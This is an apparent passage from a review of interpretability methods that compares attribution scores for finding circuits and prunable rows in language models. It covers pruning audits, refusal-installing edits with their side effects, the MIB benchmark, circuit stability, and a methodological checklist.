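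| Model | Score | KL, 50 | KL, 200 | Faithfulness, 50 | Faithfulness, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Relevance patching | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Activation size | 1.59 | 1.32 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Real patching | 1.26 | 1.22 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gradient | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Relevance patching | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
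| Gemma-2-2B | Activation size | 1.29 | 1.18 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Real patching | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | – |

Relevance patching has no general advantage over the gradient score here. On Llama, the gradient score gave clearly higher faithfulness with 50 features. On Gemma, the gradient score was slightly better on faithfulness and relevance patching slightly better on KL divergence, but both differences are small compared with the variation between prompts. With 400 features or more, the two scores gave about the same results. Activation size was the worst of the four scores in every column where it appears.

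The rows for real patching are the most surprising, since this method measures each feature's effect instead of estimating it. It does well with 50 features but hardly improves with more. Chen and colleagues explain that the features are so redundant that replacing one often changes nothing. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect. The ranking of the rest was effectively random, whereas the gradient estimates still distinguished between them. Measuring each feature's effect exactly can therefore give a worse circuit than estimating it roughly, because building a circuit requires knowing which features matter in combination.

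### What follows from a small circuit

If one score preserves a task with fewer components than another, it ranks the components better for that task and that kind of ablation. By this standard, the evidence favours LRP for MLP weights and neurons on IOI in OPT, and relevance patching for neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama. The results for real patching show that a score can do better on this comparison without measuring each component's own effect more accurately.

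A small circuit also may not be the only one for a behaviour. Suppose that components A and B can each produce the behaviour alone. Then A by itself is a circuit with a faithfulness of 1, and so is B. The completeness of A is also 1, the worst possible value, because B still produces the behaviour when A is removed. Checking completeness would therefore reveal that A is not the only circuit. When completeness is close to 0, any other circuit should share some components with the first, unless something outside the first circuit was suppressing the other one. The agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues pass this check. The OPT curves do not include it, because the researchers removed only what was outside the circuit.

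Even circuits for the same task in the same model can differ in important parts. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) report that attribution patching at high pruning rates removes the heads in the IOI circuit that steer later heads away from the repeated name. Their method, which uses attribution patching only to narrow down the candidates and then learns which connections to keep, preserves those heads. Eswar and colleagues even found largely separate sets of rows that were each sufficient for refusal.

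Transferring these results to behaviours such as toxicity is even harder, because toxic text has no single right answer and no natural partner prompt. Arora and colleagues avoided partner prompts by tracing the sum of the five highest logits, but their 50 questions still had one-word answers, as in "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons passed a threshold the researchers had chosen. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups by hand and changed the activations of each group. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing the group labelled "state" did not, although its neurons had high scores.

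*RESCUE* (2026) makes the related criticism that fast circuit methods aim to preserve a behaviour, not to find the source of an error. It proposes learning a mask from several complete replies to each prompt, so that the search takes account of what the model writes. A circuit that preserves a behaviour can also be the wrong thing to remove. For example, the agreement circuit rightly includes neurons that register plural nouns in several languages, but a model without them would probably do worse on a lot of ordinary text.

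## Testing whether the located parts cause the behaviour

If a score locates the right components, removing the lowest-scoring ones should do little harm, and removing the highest-scoring ones should do a lot. In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues tested both predictions for six scores and a random ranking, in five models with 1 to 12 billion weights.

### Removing rows from both ends of the ranking

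The researchers scored the rows of every weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks, using 128 short passages from Wikipedia. They put all of a model's rows into one list, set a share of them to zero and measured perplexity without retraining. They tried magnitude, Wanda, LRP, integrated gradients, mean activation (the average size of a row's output) and a consensus score (the average of a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients).

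The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 1.4 million such rows. Accuracy is the average, in per cent, over eight sets of questions.

| Score | Perplexity, lowest 10% removed | Accuracy, lowest 10% removed | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Accuracy, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.6 | 67.1 | 10.6 | 67.1 | 10.6 |
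| Consensus | 16.2 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 39.2 | 1.5 million |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 58.4 | 97.8 | 38.3 | 1.4 million |
| LRP | 219 | 32.5 | 830 | 29.2 | 8.3 million |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 27.7 | 139,874 | 29.9 | 0.9 million |
| Wanda | 20,028 | 27.8 | 360,083 | 28.5 | 1.0 million |
| Random | 40,100 | 31.3 | 762,286 | 31.6 | 0.6 million |
| Magnitude | 2.2 million | 30.1 | 1.1 million | 30.8 | 2.0 million |

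Integrated gradients and the consensus score are clearly the best at finding rows that can be removed with the least damage. Even so, the model with a perplexity of 97.8 is badly damaged and has also lost 29 points of accuracy.

Neither pruned model works, though perplexity is far lower with LRP (830) than with Wanda (360,083). Accuracy is slightly lower after pruning with LRP than after removing random rows. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so the model pruned with Wanda predicts worse than uniform guessing.

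Differences between perplexities this large mean little. The order of a random ranking is arbitrary, yet removing 30 per cent of the rows from one end or the other gives perplexities that differ by more than 100,000. Eswar and colleagues calculate how much more damage removing the highest-scoring rows does than removing the lowest-scoring ones. They find the largest gap for LRP, but most of that gap reflects how badly an already ruined model predicts. Smaller cuts are more informative. Removing the highest-scoring 5 per cent of rows raised perplexity to 611,000 with LRP and 653,000 with integrated gradients, while the two averages for removing 5 per cent at random were 101 and 5,647. Both methods therefore find rows that the model depends on heavily.

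The 5 per cent of rows that Wanda scored lowest were also vital in this model, since removing them raised perplexity to 77,800. In Gemma-3-12B, removing Wanda's lowest 10 per cent changed neither perplexity nor average accuracy, while LRP and integrated gradients did some damage. The lack of change under Wanda suggests that the text never used those rows. They may belong to the model's image layers, since Gemma 3 also processes images. But removing Wanda's lowest 15 per cent raised Gemma's perplexity from 19 to about 15,000.

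### Why Wanda fails on whole rows

Wanda did about as well as LRP in the compression test of Hatefi and colleagues, which compared weights only within their row and kept half of the weights for every output. The audit instead adds up the Wanda scores in each row and compares the totals across the whole model. A row's total is roughly how large its output could become if all its inputs' contributions had the same sign, so it depends on the scale of the layer. Suppose inputs are typically 0.1 in an early layer and 10 in a late one. An early row with two weights of 1 gets a total of 0.2, and a late row with two weights of 0.1 gets 2. The audit would remove the early row first, even if everything after it depends on it.

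One of the audit's controls suggests that the choice of layers matters a great deal. Eswar and colleagues removed random rows but took as many from each layer as LRP had. Perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B was 459, compared with 830 for LRP and 762,286 when the random rows came from anywhere in the model. On Qwen3-8B, the control also gave a lower perplexity than LRP (649 against 724). At this pruning rate, then, LRP's advantage over random removal from anywhere in the model came from how many rows it removed in each layer, and its choice of rows within the layers added nothing.

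Integrated gradients passed the same test. Its rows gave a perplexity of 98 on Llama, against 1,301 for random rows with the same distribution over layers. Eswar and colleagues report that the consensus score beats both controls, but they don't discuss LRP's failure against its own control. They also don't rank Wanda's totals separately within each layer, which would show how much of Wanda's failure comes from comparing totals across layers.

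The researchers suggest that rows on which LRP and integrated gradients disagree carry extra information. When they removed rows that were in the lowest 30 per cent by LRP but not by integrated gradients, perplexity rose only to 28.0, against 66.1 with the consensus score. But the two lowest-30-per-cent lists share about two thirds of their rows, so the disputed rows make up only about 10 per cent of the model, unless the researchers added others. Removing that many rows by the consensus score gave a perplexity of 16.2.

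### A repeatable ranking can be wrong

A check that takes less computation is to recompute a score on other texts and see whether the ranking changes. Between 8 and 128 texts, the rank correlation was 0.9998 for Wanda, 0.994 for mean activation and 0.913 for LRP, the lowest of the scores. But when the researchers removed the rows rated least important, the damage was far greater with Wanda and mean activation than with LRP or integrated gradients.

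Wanda's ranking is so stable because much of the score is the weight itself, which is the same for every text. A score can therefore be repeatable simply because it depends little on the data. However, a less stable score is not necessarily better. Integrated gradients was more stable than LRP and also did less damage at 30 per cent, on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

The rankings also conflict. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda's scores correlated at −0.43 with LRP's and −0.58 with integrated gradients'. Someone who switched from Wanda to either of the other methods would tend to remove rows that Wanda had marked for keeping. Repeating any one of the calculations on new texts would not reveal this conflict.

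### Installing refusal

Rows that matter for text in general are easier to find than rows behind one behaviour. For the second test, Eswar and colleagues used the margin between refusal and compliance tokens to find rows that push a model towards complying with harmful requests. They then zeroed these rows and counted how many harmful requests the model refused.

The control was three sets of random rows, each with the same number of rows in each layer as the LRP set. If the random rows had worked as well, LRP would have found the right layers but not the right rows within them. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with all figures except perplexity in per cent. "Over-refusal" is the share of refused prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, and "arithmetic" is accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Before editing, over-refusal was about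 30 per cent and arithmetic about 51 per cent.

| Type of harm | Rows removed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows | Perplexity, LRP rows | Over-refusal, LRP rows | Arithmetic, LRP rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 81.4 | 27.4 | 13 | 78 | 29.2 |
| Crime | 2 | 92.6 | 26.4 | 13 | 88 | 18.8 |
| Adult | 1 | 49.8 | 4.3 | 13 | 68 | 22.7 |
| Medical | 10 | 76.8 | 0.3 | 40 | 62 | 0 |
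| Legal | 10 | 56.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 68 | 0 |

The LRP rows beat the control by a wide margin for every type of harm. The choice of rows within the layers clearly matters here, unlike in the general test.

The margin over the control still exaggerates the effect of the edit. The unedited model already refused 48.8 per cent of the hateful requests, and removing the LRP rows raised this by 33 points. The margin is 54 points because removing random rows lowered refusal. The procedure for choosing the LRP rows also avoids those that matter for ordinary text, while the random sets may include them. Removing a random tenth of a model's rows may therefore leave it unable to write a coherent refusal, which could explain the 0.3 per cent on medical requests. A stricter test would remove random rows that are equally unimportant for ordinary text, and also report the model's perplexity after their removal.

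The hate edit had large side effects. The edited model refused only 0.4 per cent of the harmless requests paired with the harmful ones, but 78 per cent of those in OR-Bench-Hard, so a check of only the paired requests would have missed most of the over-refusal. The model also lost more than two fifths of its accuracy in arithmetic, although its perplexity hardly rose. Removing any rows may cause part of this loss, since zeroing a random 1 per cent of them lowered accuracy by 43 points.

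After the medical and legal edits, the model could no longer do the arithmetic problems. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to the number of rows these edits require, not the scoring method, but the scoring method affected that number. With integrated gradients, removing only 1 per cent of the rows produced refusal rates of 57.6 per cent on medical requests and 54.0 per cent on legal requests, with a perplexity of 13. The model still lost 33 and 45 points in arithmetic, respectively.

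Removing the rows selected by mean activation moved the behaviour in the wrong direction, lowering refusal of hateful requests from 48.8 to 12.4 per cent. Very few of the top rows differed much between harmful and harmless prompts, and the researchers think the edit removed parts that support refusal.

The way they measured refusal also has a weakness. The margin depends on opening words such as "Unfortunately", and the classifier that judged the replies is sensitive to such phrases too, so a model that learned only to begin like a refusal could pass. The edits also worked on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where the edited model refused 94 per cent of those involving hate. This shows that the edits carry over to new prompts, but the same classifier judged the replies. People, or a different kind of classifier, would need to read them to establish whether the model actually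 refused.

### Different rows, same refusal

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but with largely different rows. In all four models tested, the Jaccard index between the two methods' top 1 per cent of rows was between 0.03 and 0.06. This means each list shared about 6 to 11 per cent of its rows with the other, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

The choice of rows depended more on the method than on the behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, the rows LRP chose for hate and for crime had a Jaccard index of 0.445, whereas the rows LRP and integrated gradients chose for hate had an index of 0.049.

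Two sets of rows with no overlap can each change the behaviour when removed, if many rows contribute a little. Suppose the margin between refusing and complying is −3, and 100 rows each lower it by 0.1. Removing any 40 of them raises it to 1, and 100 rows are enough for two separate sets of 40. In this example, no row is individually necessary or a backup for another. One per cent of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B is nearly 14,000, which leaves room for many such sets.

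Two separate sets of rows can also belong to one chain of computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 44 per cent of LRP's top rows for hate were in the last third of the layers, while 40 per cent of those from integrated gradients were in the first third. If the late rows pass on what the early rows compute, removing either set has the same effect. Removing both together would help to test this. The sets probably lie on the same chain if removing the second adds nothing to the effect of removing the first, and they probably contribute separately if the two effects add up.

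The experiment doesn't show that a method has found the only mechanism of refusal. Eswar and colleagues claim only that the rows are sufficient and specific, not that they are necessary or unique.

The better method also depended on the model. On the two smaller Llama models, integrated gradients gave higher refusal rates than LRP in nine of ten comparisons, for example 92.4 against 75.2 per cent on hate in the smallest. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method gave the higher rate in five of ten. Some of these differences could be sampling error, such as 82.4 against 84.4 per cent on hate in Llama-3.1-8B. But LRP's lead on hate in Qwen3-8B, 96.2 against 90.6 per cent, is larger than sampling error would explain, so a researcher who chose a method by testing a small Llama model would have chosen the worse one for that case.

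### A common benchmark for circuits

These experiments use different models, prompts and measures of success, which makes it hard to compare methods across papers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its tasks are IOI, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of objects, and school science questions. The average of 2.13 for GIM, the modified gradient method, and the 0.08 for relevance patching come from this benchmark.

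A researcher submits a score for each connection in a model. The benchmark then builds circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the connections, and replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from a partner prompt. The faithfulness of the nine circuits forms a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

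CPR and CMD can favour different circuits. Leaving out parts that work against the right answer can push a circuit's faithfulness above 1. This raises its CPR, where higher is better. It also raises its CMD, where lower is better, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CMD is therefore the better guide for explaining a behaviour.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the organisers tested them on prompts the teams had not seen. The table gives some of the results. "Ensemble" combines three gradient scores with a learned mask, and "edge selection" changes how one builds a circuit from integrated gradients.

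| Method | CMD, GPT-2, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD, Llama-3.1, colours | CPR, GPT-2, IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR, Llama-3.1, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| Real patching | – | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | – |
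| Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 2.43 | 1.88 | – |
| Edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.22 |

On IOI, the best CMD scores are so close to zero that the task hardly separates the methods any more. The colour questions separate them better. Edge selection has the best CPR on those questions but by far the worst CMD, so its circuits perform the task well without closely matching the whole model's behaviour. Actually patching one connection at a time works well on GPT-2 but does worse than integrated gradients on Qwen. As with transcoder features, measuring the exact effect of each part doesn't always produce the best circuit.

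No family of scores is clearly best overall. For CPR, Edin and colleagues report the best results with GIM, a gradient method that borrows from LRP. For CMD, where lower is better, relevance patching and plain attribution patching have equal averages on Llama-3.1, but their results differ by task. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, relevance patching did better on the harder science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on the easier ones (0.15 against 0.11). These figures come from the methods' own developers, and GIM's are for the public test prompts, so they can't be ranked together with the competition results. None of these comparisons includes magnitude or Wanda.

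### Circuits that change with the sample

Average scores can hide the fact that a connection's score is positive in some samples of prompts and negative in others. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, a paper on edge selection, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed integrated gradients on ten samples of prompts for the same task. On IOI in GPT-2, 9.1 per cent of the connections with non-negligible scores changed sign between samples. On the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, the figure was 6.5 per cent.

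Keeping only connections whose scores had a consistent sign raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task on the validation prompts. But it worsened CMD in four of them, including IOI in Qwen-2.5, where CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Connections whose scores change sign can evidently contribute to the model's behaviour, so one can't discard them all as noise.

They also replaced the usual step-by-step construction of a circuit with an exact search for the connected set with the highest total score. The totals were much higher, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. This suggests that the scores are too inaccurate for a better search to help much.

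Some of the variation between prompts comes from the model rather than the estimates. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* compares gradient scores with exact patching in GPT-2 small. The exact effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the average. That is accurate enough for connections far above the cut-off, but not for the many close to it.

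The researchers then drew 100 samples from each dataset, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit in each sample. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. It would be surprising if rewording the prompts really mattered less than redrawing them. The averages are not quite comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

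Small choices in the calculation can change a circuit as much as new data can. In a Llama model with one billion weights, combining scores for the Greater-Than task by their median instead of their sum reduced the circuit's overlap with a reference circuit from 0.57 to 0.09. Yet the median and sum circuits each disagreed with the full model on 20 per cent of prompts. The study's IOI circuits in the same model were also unstable, but they are weaker evidence about circuits that work, because they had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

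*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a sensible minimum, but Wanda's misleading sets of rows would pass it easily.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduces one source of instability. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by a component's total change in activation. This treats the activation as changing equally at every step, but it can change unevenly when researchers move the model's input in steps rather than the activation itself. For example, the activation might rise by 0.1 in the first step, where the gradient is 10, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The usual method multiplies the average gradient of 5 by the total change of 1, which gives 5. Multiplying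 each gradient by the change in its own step gives 10 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 1, which is the actual contribution along this path.

To test this second calculation, the researchers drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. The circuits it produced from different samples overlapped with each other at least as much as the usual method's circuits did, and often more.

Circuits can also vary from prompt to prompt, and more samples or better gradients will not remove this variation. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with a lot of overlap within each group and hardly any between them. This does not directly contradict the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases in the other study, because those circuits came from scores averaged over whole datasets.

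If Wu and colleagues are right, an average over several templates mixes several circuits, and an edit based on it may fail on a new kind of sentence. In one of their examples, a change that favoured plural verbs in one prompt favoured singular verbs in another. They also examined models trained to have few non-zero weights, which other researchers had proposed as a way to get simpler circuits. In these models, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but for one task the overlap with other tasks' circuits rose to about the same level. Having fewer non-zero weights may simply force the model to use the same parts for everything.

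This is a serious problem for toxicity and repetition, where the prompts have no common template. The 93 toxic prompts for OPT may have involved several different circuits. That might be one reason the edit's effect varied so much between prompts, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Poor faithfulness on a single prompt can reflect a small absolute error, because faithfulness divides by the full model's response, which can be close to zero. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit's error is 20 times the correct value but only 0.2 in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues trace the most extreme values to such prompts. Averaging the responses before dividing, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids most of the problem.

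### A checklist

Eswar and colleagues recommend reporting whether an edit is sufficient and specific, what drawbacks it has, and whether it works in another architecture. The other results suggest also using a second scoring method and strictly separating prompts.

1. Held-out prompts: score the components on one set of prompts, choose how many to remove on a second, and report the result on a third. The third set should include wordings or sources that the others lack.
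2. Layer-matched random control: remove random components, with the same number in each layer, and repeat this with several draws. Report the perplexity of these models and the behaviour of the unedited model as well, so that a control that merely breaks the model is easy to spot.
3. Utility cost: measure perplexity and at least one skill that is easily lost, such as arithmetic. For a refusal edit, include harmless prompts that look harmful.
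4. Second model: repeat the whole procedure on a model from another family, including the comparison between scores.
5. Second method: locate the components again with a different kind of score. Report how far the two sets overlap, whether each works alone, and whether removing both has a larger effect than removing one.
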